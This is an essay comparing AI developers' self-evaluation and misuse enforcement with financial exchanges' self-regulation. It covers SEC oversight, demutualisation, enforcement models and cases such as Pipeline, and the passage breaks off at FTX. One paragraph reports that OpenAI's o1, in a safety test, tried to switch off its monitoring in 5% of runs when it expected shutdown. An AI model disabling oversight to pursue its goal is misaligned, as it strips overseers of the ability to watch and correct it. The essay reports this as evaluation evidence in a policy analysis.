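# Conflicts of Interest When AI Developers Evaluate and Police Their Own Products

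## What do AI developers police, and why compare them with exchanges?

Companies that train large AI models test their own models for danger, decide whether the results justify a release, and police the customers who use them. They also earn their money from releases and from those customers. Financial exchanges have had a similar arrangement for much longer. An exchange profits when people trade, and it is also the first to investigate suspicious trades. Exchanges in the United States have done both under federal supervision since 1934, so there is a long record of failures and attempts to fix them.

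An exchange mostly polices other people's conduct, as a statute requires, whereas a developer testing its own model judges itself and in most places has no supervisor. The European Union is a partial exception. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says the EU's AI Act requires developers to tell EU and national authorities how they reduce risk, among other things. In the United States, President Trump hosted AI executives in September 2026 for the signing of a voluntary safety pact. *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an Associated Press story KQED published the following month, sums up the White House's stance on regulating AI as "don't do it".

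Policymakers have drawn the comparison with finance too. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with industry input. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that industry and government could soon converge on the idea. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts that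 such a body could be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

FINRA is a natural model for an industry-wide body. It fits a single developer less well because it runs no stock exchange and so doesn't need to attract business to a marketplace of its own. A developer that both sells a model and judges it is more like an exchange.

### How an exchange earns its money

Exchanges sell trading, listings and data. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and several large futures markets, reported in its 2025 accounts, *20th consecutive year of record revenues*, that its exchanges earned $5,411 million after rebates and similar costs. Of this, $3,885 million came from transactions, $1,031 million from data and connections to its systems, and $495 million from listings, the fees that companies pay to have their securities on the exchange. The transaction figure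 includes $395 million of other income, some of it from fines and regulatory fees.

Most of the trading income comes from futures, with energy contracts alone bringing in $2,182 million. Trading in shares and stock options earned $467 million, slightly less than listings did. So listed companies can matter as much to a stock exchange's income as the firms that trade there, and the exchange has to police both.

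### What it polices, and who watches it

*Regulatory Issues Arising from Exchange Evolution* (2006), a report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, divides an exchange's policing into three areas. The first is members, the brokerage and trading firms with the right to trade on the exchange. The exchange decides which firms to admit and, in some countries, also checks their finances and sales practices. The second is products, which for a stock exchange means setting standards for listed companies. The third is trading. Staff watch orders and prices for signs of manipulation or other abuse, investigate, and discipline firms that break the rules. The U.S. Code requires an exchange's rules to provide for penalties ranging from censure and fines to suspension and expulsion.

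In American law, a *self-regulatory organisation* (SRO) is a private body with legal power to write and enforce rules for an industry, under a government regulator. An SRO is also a *front-line regulator*, meaning that it monitors conduct day to day and acts before any government agency does.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the government regulator that oversees the US stock exchanges. Its powers are set out in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. No exchange can register without the SEC's approval. An exchange that wants to change a rule must file the text with the SEC, which publishes it and takes comments. The SEC then has 45 days from publication, which it can extend to 90, to approve the change, reject it or open formal proceedings. If it does none of these, the law treats the change as approved. Some changes,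 including those to fees, take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes a recent example of the procedure. In December 2026, the exchange filed proposals for annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting on them. An exchange can write rules about AI safety, but it must first submit them to a public agency.

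The SEC can also act against an exchange that polices badly. In September 2000, four options exchanges settled SEC allegations that included failing to enforce their own rules on handling orders and reporting trades. The SEC cited the case in its 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, where it asked the public whether the whole system needed changing.

The same paper explains why Congress gave private bodies this power despite knowing of the conflict of interest. The 1934 law followed the crash of 1929 and hearings that exposed the NYSE's failures to investigate manipulation. But Congress thought that policing the industry's inner workings from Washington would cost too much, and that trading was complicated enough to require insiders' knowledge. For 18 years, the SEC tried the alternative on a small scale by directly regulating brokers that belonged to no SRO. Congress ended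 the programme in 1983, after a House committee found it needlessly costly and a drain on SEC staff.

Defenders of a leading role for AI developers can make the cost and expertise arguments at least as strongly. But the SEC paper also describes a large official study from 1961–63, which concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their member firms and that their policing falters without "pointed stimuli" from a watchful SEC. On this account, delegation worked because the SEC oversaw the SROs.

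### From club to company

Most exchanges began as clubs. *Demutualization of Financial Exchanges* (Bradley, 2001) recounts that traders in London closed their market to outsiders in 1801, partly to enforce discipline and to pay for enforcing it. In such a club, or "mutual", the owners and the customers are largely the same people. *Demutualisation* is the conversion of an exchange from a body owned by its trading members into a for-profit company owned by shareholders. It lets an exchange raise money from outside investors, but also exposes it to ordinary company risks such as hostile takeovers. In August 2000 the owner of the Stockholm exchange launched a hostile bid for the London Stock Exchange, which fought it off. By October 2006, IOSCO counted 19 exchanges or their parent companies with publicly listed shares in the jurisdictions it surveyed. Demutualisation changed who might press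 an exchange to weaken its policing. Members of a mutual could press it to leave them alone, while shareholders may prefer not to spend on policing at all, although many exchanges reply that their business depends on a good reputation.

### The two jobs of an AI developer

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its first policing job is to run *safety evaluations* before release, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. Testers typically run a model through the same situation many times and count how often it behaves in a particular way. One such test led OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. It tried to switch off the monitoring in 5% of runs, according to OpenAI's report on the model.

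A developer needs a standard to judge whether a model with a number like 5% is fit for release. Many leading developers have published one as a *safety framework*, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a threshold is crossed. The developer writes the framework, usually runs or commissions the tests, reads the results and makes the decision. In a 2025 report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues found that risk evaluations of some prominent models came from the developers or their contractors. Outsiders could see little of the reasoning. In a 2024 index of major developers' openness, which the report cites, the average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against them.

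Once customers are using a model, the developer's second job is *misuse enforcement*, which means detecting and punishing users who break its usage rules, for example by closing their accounts. These rules commonly forbid such things as fraud or help with building weapons. This part of a developer's work most resembles an exchange disciplining its members, because in both cases the company polices somebody else. Enforcement depends on customers reaching the model through a service the developer controls. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without an account that the developer could close.

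### Three conflicts of interest

The word "conflict" covers several different problems here, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

**Judging one's own product.** An exchange has to judge itself when it lists its own shares or its parent's. Intercontinental Exchange, for example, owns the NYSE and is listed on it. IOSCO asked whether an exchange in that position should approve its own listing documents, and whether it could credibly act against itself or its parent after a breach of the listing rules. This is only one of an exchange's hundreds or thousands of listings, and regulators can make special arrangements for it, whereas AI developers normally judge their own products. OpenAI decided that the o1 result was no bar to selling o1. That decision may well have been right, since Bommasani and colleagues think that this finding and several similar ones probably did not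 show an immediate risk. But OpenAI would have lost sales if it had decided otherwise.

A platform's operator may favour its own *affiliate*, a business under common ownership with the operator that uses the platform. In 2001 the Pacific Exchange, a US stock and options exchange, proposed to move its share trading to an electronic system called ArcaEx. ArcaEx owned a broker, Wave Securities, which would be a member of the exchange and carry orders to and from the system. The SEC recognised that such a broker might get better information or faster execution than its rivals. It allowed the arrangement on conditions, including that the Pacific Exchange not be mainly responsible for examining Wave.

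The user an AI developer favours may be the developer itself. Companies use their own models, including unreleased ones, in research and operations. A developer could withhold a model from customers as too risky and still use it internally under looser rules. Bommasani and colleagues list use inside AI companies among the settings where human control of a model may be hard to maintain, and note that biosecurity rules cover internal research whether or not anything is released. They are concerned with oversight in general and document no case of a developer favouring itself.

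**A company that polices its customers may go easy on those who pay it, or hard on those who compete with it.** The best-known exchange example is the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, which in the 1990s both policed brokers and owned the Nasdaq market. Nasdaq depended on quotes from market makers, dealers who stand ready to buy and sell, and they had a dominant role in NASD's governance and disciplinary committees. Day-trading firms, which used Nasdaq's small-order system to trade quickly against those quotes, had no comparable voice. The SEC found in 1996 that NASD staff had put the day traders through special "sweep" examinations and devoted substantial resources to disciplining them, while pursuing market makers' violations far less aggressively. Favoring the market makers, who were NASD's important customers, thus also meant being severe with the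 firms that cost them money.

An exchange or AI developer that depends on a few customers is more likely to be lenient with them. In 2003, one member firm accounted for about 47% of the transaction charges at the National Stock Exchange, a small American market, so expelling that firm would have hurt the exchange badly. A developer with one very large corporate customer would face the same temptation to be lenient if that customer broke the developer's usage rules.

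There is some evidence that AI developers enforce their rules too severely, though it concerns critics and not competitors. Bommasani and colleagues report that developers' terms of service often forbid independent safety research, and earlier work they cite found that companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who expose flaws in their systems. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such testing. A rule against misuse can therefore also discourage people whose findings would embarrass the company. This evidence is weaker than in the NASD case, where the SEC could compare how the same enforcement staff treated two groups of firms.

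## Does the profit motive make an exchange police more or less?

When exchanges began to sell shares to the public, regulators worried that the new owners would spend less on policing. The SEC wrote in its 2004 paper on self-regulation that shareholder-owned SROs "may commit insufficient funds to regulatory operations". The International Monetary Fund expressed a similar concern in 2005. That year, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, asked the public whether a for-profit exchange might try to attract trading by being lax.

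Reiffen and Robe (2008), in *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, argue that this worry leaves out the investors. Both worked at the CFTC but wrote in a personal capacity. Investors know that brokers can cheat them. An exchange that visibly stops catching cheats will lose some investors' trades and the fees on them, so saving on enforcement can be expensive. To find out which effect is stronger, Reiffen and Robe mathematically modeled how an exchange would act under each kind of owner. In their model, the shareholder-owned exchange enforced rules that protect customers from their own brokers more strictly.

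### Why members prefer rewards and shareholders prefer inspections

The model has a customer, an agent who trades on her behalf, and an exchange. The agent, in practice a broker or dealer, gets either a good price for the customer or a bad one, and she cannot see which. If he gets the good price, he can report the bad one and keep the difference. This lie stands for a range of real abuses. In front-running, for example, a broker who receives a customer's buy order buys for himself before filling it, which can push up the price the customer pays.

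Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The exchange announces how often it will inspect reports of a bad price, and the penalty for lying.
2. The customer offers the agent a fee for each of the two outcomes.
3. The agent trades, sees the price and reports it, truthfully or not.
4. The exchange inspects some of the reports, at a cost, and makes any liar it finds pay the customer.

The exchange has no need to inspect reports of a good price, since nobody gains by pretending to owe a customer more than he does. The penalty cannot exceed what the agent has, which is the stolen money plus his own wealth. He stays honest if lying would cost him, on average, at least as much as it brings in:

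inspection rate × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the good price is $1,000 better than the bad one, and an agent caught lying loses the $1,000 he took plus $9,000 of his own, or $10,000 in total. If an honest agent has to hand over the whole $1,000, lying gains him $1,000. The exchange must then inspect 10% of bad-price reports to deter him, because 10% of $10,000 is $1,000. If the exchange would also suspend him, costing him $10,000 of future income, the penalty becomes $20,000 and inspecting 5% is enough.

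This agrees with Reiffen and Robe's formula for a shareholder-owned exchange, in which the inspection rate equals the gain from cheating divided by the gain plus the agent's wealth. In the example, that is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,000), or 10%. They note that "wealth" can stand for the earnings an agent would lose if the exchange suspended him, which lowers the rate to 5%.

Besides relying on inspection, the customer can pay the agent to be honest. If she lets him keep $200 of the $1,000 whenever he reports a good price, lying gains him only $800 more than telling the truth, and an inspection rate of 8% will deter him. So when an exchange inspects less, its customers have to pay agents more for honesty.

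At a member-owned exchange, the agents are the owners. They want the reward to be large, so they want few inspections. But if they cut inspections too far, the customer would find trading too expensive and leave. The exchange therefore chooses the lowest inspection rate at which she still trades.

A shareholder-owned exchange gains nothing from the agents' rewards. If it inspects more, the customer can pay the agents less to stay honest and gains more from each trade. The exchange can then raise its trading fee by the same amount without losing the customer. It keeps increasing inspections until the agents earn just enough to keep working.

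To complete the example, suppose that half of all trades get the good price, that each inspection costs $100, and that the customer will go elsewhere unless trading leaves her at least $396 better off, on average, than the bad price would. The averages per trade are then as follows:

| | Member-owned exchange | Shareholder-owned exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad-price reports inspected | 8% | 10% |
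| Customer's gain before the exchange's fee | $400 | $500 |
| Exchange's fee | $4 | $104 |
| Customer's gain after the fee | $396 | $396 |
| Agent's earnings above his costs | $100 | $0 |
| Cost of inspections | $4 | $5 |
| Exchange's profit | $0 | $99 |

In this model, the shareholders' exchange spends one dollar more on inspections and collects a hundred dollars more in fees, but the customer is no better or worse off. Stricter policing moves money from brokers to shareholders. The customer benefits only if she has a better alternative, which would force either exchange to offer her more.

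The difference in strictness can also be small. In Reiffen and Robe's numerical illustration, a shareholder-owned exchange inspects 49% of suspect reports and a member-owned one 48%. The gap can be larger when some agents are much richer than others. An exchange may then set a penalty high enough to deter the rich with few inspections, while agents with little to lose keep cheating. Members may disagree about this policy, since the poorer agents profit from it. When between about 83% and 88% of the agents in the illustration are rich, a shareholder-owned exchange still inspects 49% of suspect reports and nobody cheats, whereas a member-owned exchange run for its poorer members inspects fewer than 40% and lets them cheat. Above that range, both kinds of exchange allow some cheating, because stopping it would cost more than it brought in.

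### What customers can see

All this depends on customers knowing how often the exchange inspects. Reiffen and Robe assume they do, but concede that in practice they may not. An exchange could then announce an inspection rate of 10%, wait for customers to settle their agents' fees, and inspect less. They think a member-owned exchange would have a stronger incentive to do this, because its owners would also keep the proceeds of cheating. A shareholder-owned exchange would save only the cost of the inspections, and the cut might show in its annual report. Both kinds of exchange would have a reputation to protect.

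Investors may not be able to see much of how an exchange polices its market. *Global Market Surveillance* (Cumming and Johan, 2006) describes a tradition of secrecy in market surveillance, usually justified on the grounds that openness would help manipulators avoid detection. An annual report may show how much an exchange spends on enforcement, but a large budget doesn't guarantee good enforcement.

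Competition makes this more serious. Reiffen and Robe's model has a single exchange and treats the customer's other options as background. Caglio and Pescatori (2013), in *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy*, modelled two for-profit exchanges competing for trades, again with brokers who may misreport. When investors could not fully judge how well each exchange's monitoring worked, and contracts could not cover every eventuality, competition produced a race to the bottom in enforcement and left society worse off than a single monopoly exchange would have. An exchange has little reason to pay for good policing if customers cannot tell it from bad policing at a cheaper rival. The comparison does not cover member-owned exchanges, but it makes Reiffen and Robe's result much less reassuring.

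Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, said in Markets Media's *Is It Time to Revamp Market Policing?* (2016) that American officials had encouraged exchanges to compete without taking into account the consequences for policing.

Member ownership does not guarantee good oversight. The best-known American failures of exchange policing, at Nasdaq in the 1990s and the NYSE in the early 2000s, happened before either market had public shareholders.

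### What the threat of government enforcement adds

Reiffen and Robe adapted their model from *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005), which studies an SRO run for its members and finds that such an SRO investigates less often than customers would choose. The agents compete for customers, which would normally hold down their earnings, but together they control enforcement, and that gives them market power. The $100 that an agent earns per trade at the member-owned exchange in the example comes from this power.

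DeMarzo and colleagues then added a government that can also investigate. The threat of government investigation makes the SRO enforce more, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in. For example, if the exchange's members would prefer to inspect 8% of reports, but the government would start its own inspections if they inspected fewer than 9%, they inspect 9%.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment and confirmed them. In the theory, government oversight can undo most of the agents' market power even if the government inspects less efficiently than the SRO. An experiment like this can show that people respond to the incentives as the theory predicts, but not that real exchanges believe their regulator's threats.

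If the theory is right, the number of cases a regulator takes over is a poor measure of its influence. An agency that hardly ever takes over a case might be responsible for much of the exchange's effort, or it might be neglecting its oversight. The official study of 1961–63, which found that SROs' policing faltered without pressure from the SEC, fits the theory well.

Reiffen and Robe think the same threat would do less good at a shareholder-owned exchange, which already inspects as much as it can without driving agents away. In their model, customers gain nothing from further inspections. They would rather have the government check that the exchange delivers what it promised, by reviewing its enforcement budget and then its actual spending. This would be a smaller job than inspecting the agents directly, but the regulator would still need access to the exchange's books.

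Official policing of any kind may also harm customers by displacing their own way of disciplining agents, which is to avoid those with poor results. This method is crude because it can punish an honest agent for bad luck, whereas an investigation leads to punishment only if it uncovers fraud. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), an SRO's investigations can displace this informal discipline and leave the agents better off and their customers worse off.

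### When the victims are outsiders

Reiffen and Robe limit their conclusion to trade-practice rules, which govern how brokers and dealers carry out customers' orders. It doesn't cover the standards for listed companies, the bans on insider trading and price manipulation, or the rules that keep member firms solvent. Trade-practice cases still made up most of the enforcement at American futures exchanges in the decade before they wrote. The government usually handled price manipulation there.

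The restriction matters because some abuses harm people who aren't the exchange's customers. A broker who cheats his customer harms somebody whose fees the exchange wants to keep. A trader who manipulates the price of wheat futures harms other traders on the exchange, but he may also harm a bakery that has never traded there and whose flour contract follows the exchange's price. Because action against manipulation also protects such outsiders and, as Reiffen and Robe point out, can benefit rival exchanges, the exchange that pays the full cost of policing gets only part of the benefit.

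The incentive can fade quickly, as another invented example shows. Suppose an enforcement programme costs an exchange $100,000 a year and prevents losses of $1 million. Suppose also, generously, that the exchange can recover in fees every dollar it saves its own customers.

| Share of the losses that would fall on customers | Fees the exchange recovers | Exchange's gain or loss from the programme |
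|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $900,000 gain |
| 50% | $500,000 | $400,000 gain |
| 10% | $100,000 | breaks even |
| 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 loss |
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 loss |

The programme prevents $1 million of harm in every row of the table, but an exchange that cares only about profit would drop it once less than a tenth of that harm fell on its customers. If the offenders paid $50,000 a year in trading fees, which the exchange would lose by expelling them, the break-even point would rise to 15%. An AI developer whose paying user defrauds strangers with its model is near the bottom of the table, unless a scandal or lawsuit forces it to bear the strangers' losses. Member ownership would not help, since outsiders do not pay the members either.

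Cumming and Johan's survey offers some evidence that exchanges look after their own markets first. They sent questionnaires to the heads of market surveillance in 75 jurisdictions and received 25 replies, 16 from exchanges and 9 from government securities commissions. Exchanges that policed themselves watched for a wider range of abuses within a single market than the commissions did, but not for a wider range of abuses that span several markets, such as distorting a price in one market to profit from a trade in another. The exchanges were also less likely than the commissions to share information with other authorities, perhaps because exchanges see one another as competitors.

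This is consistent with exchanges policing most where they keep the benefit. But watching several markets at once is also technically harder and more expensive, which could produce the same pattern without any conflict of interest. The survey also relied on self-reports, and a third of those asked responded.

If investors reward good policing, exchanges that watch for more kinds of abuse should attract more trading. Cumming and Johan found almost no such relationship for surveillance within a single market (a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match), which fits poorly with Reiffen and Robe's argument. They suggest that any exchange can buy the basic software cheaply, so having it doesn't make an exchange stand out. For surveillance across markets, the correlation was 0.77. They take this partly as evidence that such surveillance attracts traders, but large markets in rich countries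 can also afford more of it.

### How to measure enforcement

*Enforcement intensity* means how much an operator looks for violations, how often it acts on them, and how heavily it punishes them. Punishments are the easiest part to count but the most misleading on their own. Ten penalties in a year could mean that an exchange caught all ten of its offenders or ten out of a thousand. In Reiffen and Robe's basic model, both kinds of exchange inspect often enough that no agent ever cheats, so neither would impose any fines, and comparing their fines would not reveal any difference in how strict they are.

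Reiffen and Robe suggest a better test, which is to check whether enforcement budgets, staff and the frequency of investigations grew after exchanges demutualised, allowing for changes in technology and competition. Their model also implies that a shareholder-owned exchange will pay more than a member-owned one for technology that makes each inspection cheaper, because it carries out more inspections. They left these tests to others. The two most detailed empirical studies of exchanges and their listed companies measure policing less directly, one by the quality of the companies' accounts and the other by the notices the companies receive for breaking the rules.

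### Listed companies after demutualisation

*Regulation takes a back seat to business concerns* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examined whether exchanges in many countries supervised their listed companies less closely after demutualising. Listing rules require companies to report their finances promptly and openly. If an exchange stops checking, the companies' reporting may get worse, which outsiders can observe.

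Huang, Kim and colleagues describe the comparison in *The Effect of Stock Exchange Demutualization on Liquidity and Transparency of Listed Firms*, an earlier version of the work. They counted an exchange as demutualised only if it had gone public and acquired many shareholders besides its brokers. They paired these exchanges with others that had not demutualised but were similar in economic development, regulation, market size and trading activity. Then they paired companies across the two groups of exchanges by industry, year and market value.

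After demutualisation, the companies' accounts showed more signs of manipulation than those of the comparison group. Profits became smoother from year to year. More companies reported profits just above zero, which can mean that they had adjusted their accounts to turn a small loss into a profit. Accruals, the income and expenses that a company records before any cash changes hands, also grew, and they leave managers more room for judgement. Accounting quality fell among companies that were already on the exchanges, so the decline did not come from admitting worse ones. The exchanges also suspended trading in companies' shares less often. However, shares became easier to trade.

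In the later version, monitoring declines only in countries with weak regulation. That fits DeMarzo and colleagues' theory, in which a self-regulatory organisation monitors more when a government can credibly threaten to do the monitoring itself. It also suggests that regulators were right to worry about demutualisation, but had less reason to worry where they were strong.

The evidence has gaps. Bad accounts are a symptom of weak monitoring, but they can have other causes. Huang and colleagues ran further tests that point to a change in oversight, but they could not separate the exchange's role from the national regulator's, and the regulator may have been the one that relaxed its oversight. In the earlier version, the results also changed when they left out certain exchanges, so some exchanges may have kept up their standards. Exchanges also did not demutualise at random. An exchange that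 expected tougher competition might have both gone public and cut back on supervision because of it.

Even taken at face value, the finding doesn't contradict Reiffen and Robe, whose model excludes listing standards. A profit-seeking exchange could sensibly be strict with brokers and lenient with listed companies. A broker's customer can take her trades elsewhere if the exchange fails to protect her. Investors misled by a company's accounts have less leverage over the exchange, while the company pays it listing fees and can move to a rival.

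### Mild enforcement and high compliance

In *Relational Enforcement of Stock Exchange Rules*, Min and Jin (2021) studied how American exchanges treat listed companies that break the rules. When an exchange tells a company that it has fallen short of the listing standards, federal law requires the company to announce this publicly. Min and Jin collected all such announcements from 2019, mostly from companies on the NYSE and Nasdaq, and interviewed practitioners.

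The reported total of 838 enforcement actions is somewhat high, because it includes 239 cases in which the company was leaving or changing exchanges by choice, often because of a merger, and 73 updates such as an extended deadline. The remaining 526 were notices of a violation or of an intention to delist, which means removing the company's shares from the exchange.

| Type of violation | Violation notices | Delisting notices | Share of all notices |
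|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical standards, such as a minimum share price of $1 | 295 | 84 | 72% |
| Late financial reports | 54 | 10 | 12% |
| Corporate governance | 60 | 1 | 12% |
| Other, such as bankruptcy or unpaid fees | 0 | 22 | 4% |

Most of this work is close to mechanical, since anyone can see that a share has fallen below $1 or that a report is late. The company may also deserve little blame for these violations, since a falling market can push down a share price. Corporate governance rules, which require, among other things, that most of a company's directors be independent of it, take more effort to check. In 37 of the 61 governance cases, the company reported itself.

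Punishment was slow and rare. The NYSE normally gives a company 18 months to correct a violation after accepting its plan, and six months if the violation is a share price below $1. Nasdaq often allows about 180 days. Min and Jin estimate that only about a quarter of companies that receive a violation notice reach the delisting stage, and 41 of the 117 companies that reached it in 2019 were still listed when they checked. The exchanges issued only three public reprimands that year.

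Nasdaq can take more than a year to remove a company that breaks its listing rules. It sent USA Technologies a first notice in October 2018 for failing to file its annual report. The company then missed quarterly reports and failed to hold an annual meeting, which led to three more notices, and it appealed twice. Nasdaq removed it in February 2020, 16 months after the first notice.

The exchanges' desire to keep listing fees could explain this patience, but so could their lack of suitable penalties. They can fine a broker, but their formal options against a listed company are to reprimand it, suspend trading in its shares or delist it. Delisting hurts the shareholders whom the rules are supposed to protect. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that had invented about $310 million of sales, saw its share price collapse in May 2020 when news broke that Nasdaq planned to delist it.

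Min and Jin expected such mild enforcement to produce poor compliance, but when they checked the boards of companies in the S&P 1500, they found none that broke the rules on board membership or committees. The index covers about 90% of the value of the American stock market. All but ten of the companies had a majority of independent directors. Those ten each had a shareholder with more than half of the votes, and the rules exempt such "controlled companies".

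Min and Jin tested whether companies would have had such boards without the rules by examining 232 controlled companies, which are free to ignore several of them. Of these, 38% lacked a majority of independent directors, and 71% used at least one exemption, so the rules do seem to change behaviour. Controlled companies are unusual, since a dominant owner has his own reasons to avoid independent directors. Min and Jin reply that a shareholder with somewhat less than half of the votes can also dominate a company, and that such companies get no exemption and comply.

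Min and Jin attribute this to what lawyers call a relational contract between an exchange and a listed company, a long-term arrangement that leaves much unwritten and depends on both sides wanting it to continue. The company benefits from the exchange's good name and its supply of buyers and sellers, while the exchange benefits from the company's fees and, if the company behaves well, its reputation. A company that complies carefully and admits mistakes builds goodwill, which it may need if its share price falls below $1 and it wants more time to recover. Min and Jin compare this to insurance, and to a road where the same police officer is on duty every day. He rarely writes a ticket, but drivers want to stay on his good side.

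On this view, the exchange can be gentle because delisting would harm companies so much that the possibility alone disciplines them. Similarly, in Reiffen and Robe's formula, a larger penalty allows fewer inspections. But such a threat works only on companies that value their listing and believe the exchange might end it.

Min and Jin do not fully rule out simpler explanations for why companies report their own violations. A company has to describe its board in a public document every year, so a breach of the board rules would be easy to spot. Min and Jin argue that fear of embarrassment can't fully explain self-reporting, because an embarrassed company would quietly fix the problem instead. But the NYSE's listing agreement requires companies to report violations, so they may report themselves more because of that requirement than out of goodwill.

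The compliance figures also cover the rules that are easiest to verify. A director who appears independent can have an undisclosed business deal with the company, which Min and Jin acknowledge they could not detect. The annual documents show each board at one moment, when companies have the most reason to make sure it complies. And the S&P 1500 leaves out many small companies, which are more likely to have trouble complying.

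Min and Jin studied one year at for-profit exchanges, with no member-owned exchange for comparison, so they cannot tell whether the profit motive made enforcement milder. Huang and colleagues do have a comparison, but they observe companies' accounts rather than what the exchanges' staff did. Neither study counts the violations that an exchange looked for and missed, which would be the most useful figure.

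Concern for reputation could lead an exchange to police more or less. Marcel Kahan, a law professor whom Min and Jin cite, argued in 1997 that an exchange would most like the public to believe that nobody breaks its rules. Every violation it uncovers undermines that belief, even if it punishes the offender, so it has a reason not to look. Min and Jin answer that one large scandal damages an exchange more than a hundred minor violations, which makes ignoring the warning signs dangerous. Their answer is persuasive for frauds that are bound to come out eventually, but less so for violations that nobody will discover unless the exchange looks for them.

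## What happened when exchanges let their own affiliates trade?

An exchange has a further reason not to look for violations when the trader belongs to the exchange or its owner. Such affiliates often start for an innocent purpose. A new market has few buyers and sellers, and customers who find nobody to trade with soon leave. The operator's own trading firm can keep them by trading with them. But that firm may then get information about other traders' orders, exemptions from rules that bind them, and more lenient treatment if it breaks the rules.

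Three cases illustrate these advantages, but their facts are not equally well established. The trading venue Pipeline settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. A jury convicted the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. The CFTC's accusation about trading by affiliates of Binance, another crypto exchange, never reached a judgment.

### Better information at Pipeline

Pipeline opened in New York in September 2004 as a "dark pool", a private trading venue that reveals little or nothing about its customers' orders. Pension funds and other large investors use dark pools to keep other traders from learning of a big order and trading ahead of it. Pipeline advertised itself as "a refuge from predators and front runners".

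According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), Pipeline had set up a trading firm a few months before the launch to keep the system busy and fill early customers' orders. In the first four months, this affiliate was the buyer or seller of 97.5% of the shares traded. From the launch to the end of 2009, its share was about 80%, so only about a fifth of the volume came from customers trading with each other. Pipeline knew that its customers generally expected to trade with other customers. After ten months, it hid the connection by giving the affiliate a name that sounded like a technology firm, and it later moved the business to another subsidiary, Milstream.

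When a customer placed a large order on Pipeline, the stock's symbol turned orange on the other customers' screens. The orange symbol did not show whether the customer was buying or selling, or at what price. The affiliate tried to work that out from market conditions, recent trades and test orders, many of which it cancelled immediately. If it decided the customer was buying, it bought the same shares on other markets and then sold them to that customer through Pipeline.

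Pipeline gave the affiliate several kinds of help with this:

| | Other customers | The affiliate |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the orange lights | On screen only, unless they were institutional investors with a data link | Data link, which it used to build a database |
| Range of acceptable prices when a light changed | Withheld from nearly everyone from some point in 2010 | Still received it |
| Minimum order sizes, meant to deter predators | Less say in setting them | Consulted, and some minimums were lowered to suit it |
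| How long a light stayed on after an order ended | Told only that the time was random | Told the exact range, about one to two minutes |
| How Pipeline judged whether a price was fair | Not told | Knew the method |

The last row mattered because Pipeline's measure could miss losses that the affiliate caused. Pipeline compared the price of each trade with the stock's average market price from ten minutes before the trade to ten minutes after it. Suppose a fund orders 100,000 shares at 10:00, when they are trading at $20.00. By 10:15, the affiliate buys 100,000 shares elsewhere at an average of $20.05, pushing the price up to $20.10. At 10:30, it sells them to the fund for $20.10 each and makes $5,000. The fund pays $10,000 more than the shares cost at 10:00. But the average price from 10:20 to 10:40 is also $20.10, so the fund gets a fair deal by Pipeline's measure.

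The numbers are invented, but the SEC found that prices had usually moved further against customers before trades with the affiliate than before trades with other customers. It added that other factors may have caused much of the difference.

Pipeline's managers had recognised the conflict of interest and tried to reduce it. From about May 2006 they paid the affiliate's traders for their profits, for giving customers good prices, and for volume, at 0.7 cents a share. The idea was sensible but seriously flawed, because they judged prices by the same 20-minute measure. *The Wall Street Journal* later quoted the affiliate's head trader as saying "I didn't care about the customers", according to *What Goes On Inside Those Dark Pools?* (2012), a blog post by the trading firm Themis Trading.

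Themis Trading also contrasted the affiliate's $32 million of trading profits from 2008 to 2010 with Pipeline's $1 million fine, but this comparison leaves out the early years. The SEC found that the affiliate lost about $19.7 million on its trading from 2004 to 2006, and that over its whole life its running costs exceeded its trading gains. Pipeline benefited mainly from charging customers a commission on every share and from being able to advertise its growth. In March 2006 it announced a record day and credited the growing number of investors using the system, although trading between customers had actually fallen that day. An operator may therefore favour an affiliate that makes no money, because the rest of the business depends on it.

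Pipeline paid $1 million, and its founder and its chairman paid $100,000 each. The violations were misleading customers, leaving the affiliate out of official filings, and failing to protect customers' confidential information. The SEC did not object to the affiliate's existence or accuse Pipeline of illegal front-running, which would have required misuse of specific information about a customer's order.

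### Exemption from the rules at FTX

Many crypto exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money. A customer deposits collateral, and if losses nearly use it up, the exchange automatically closes the position. This is called liquidation, and it protects the exchange and its other customers from losses the trader cannot pay.

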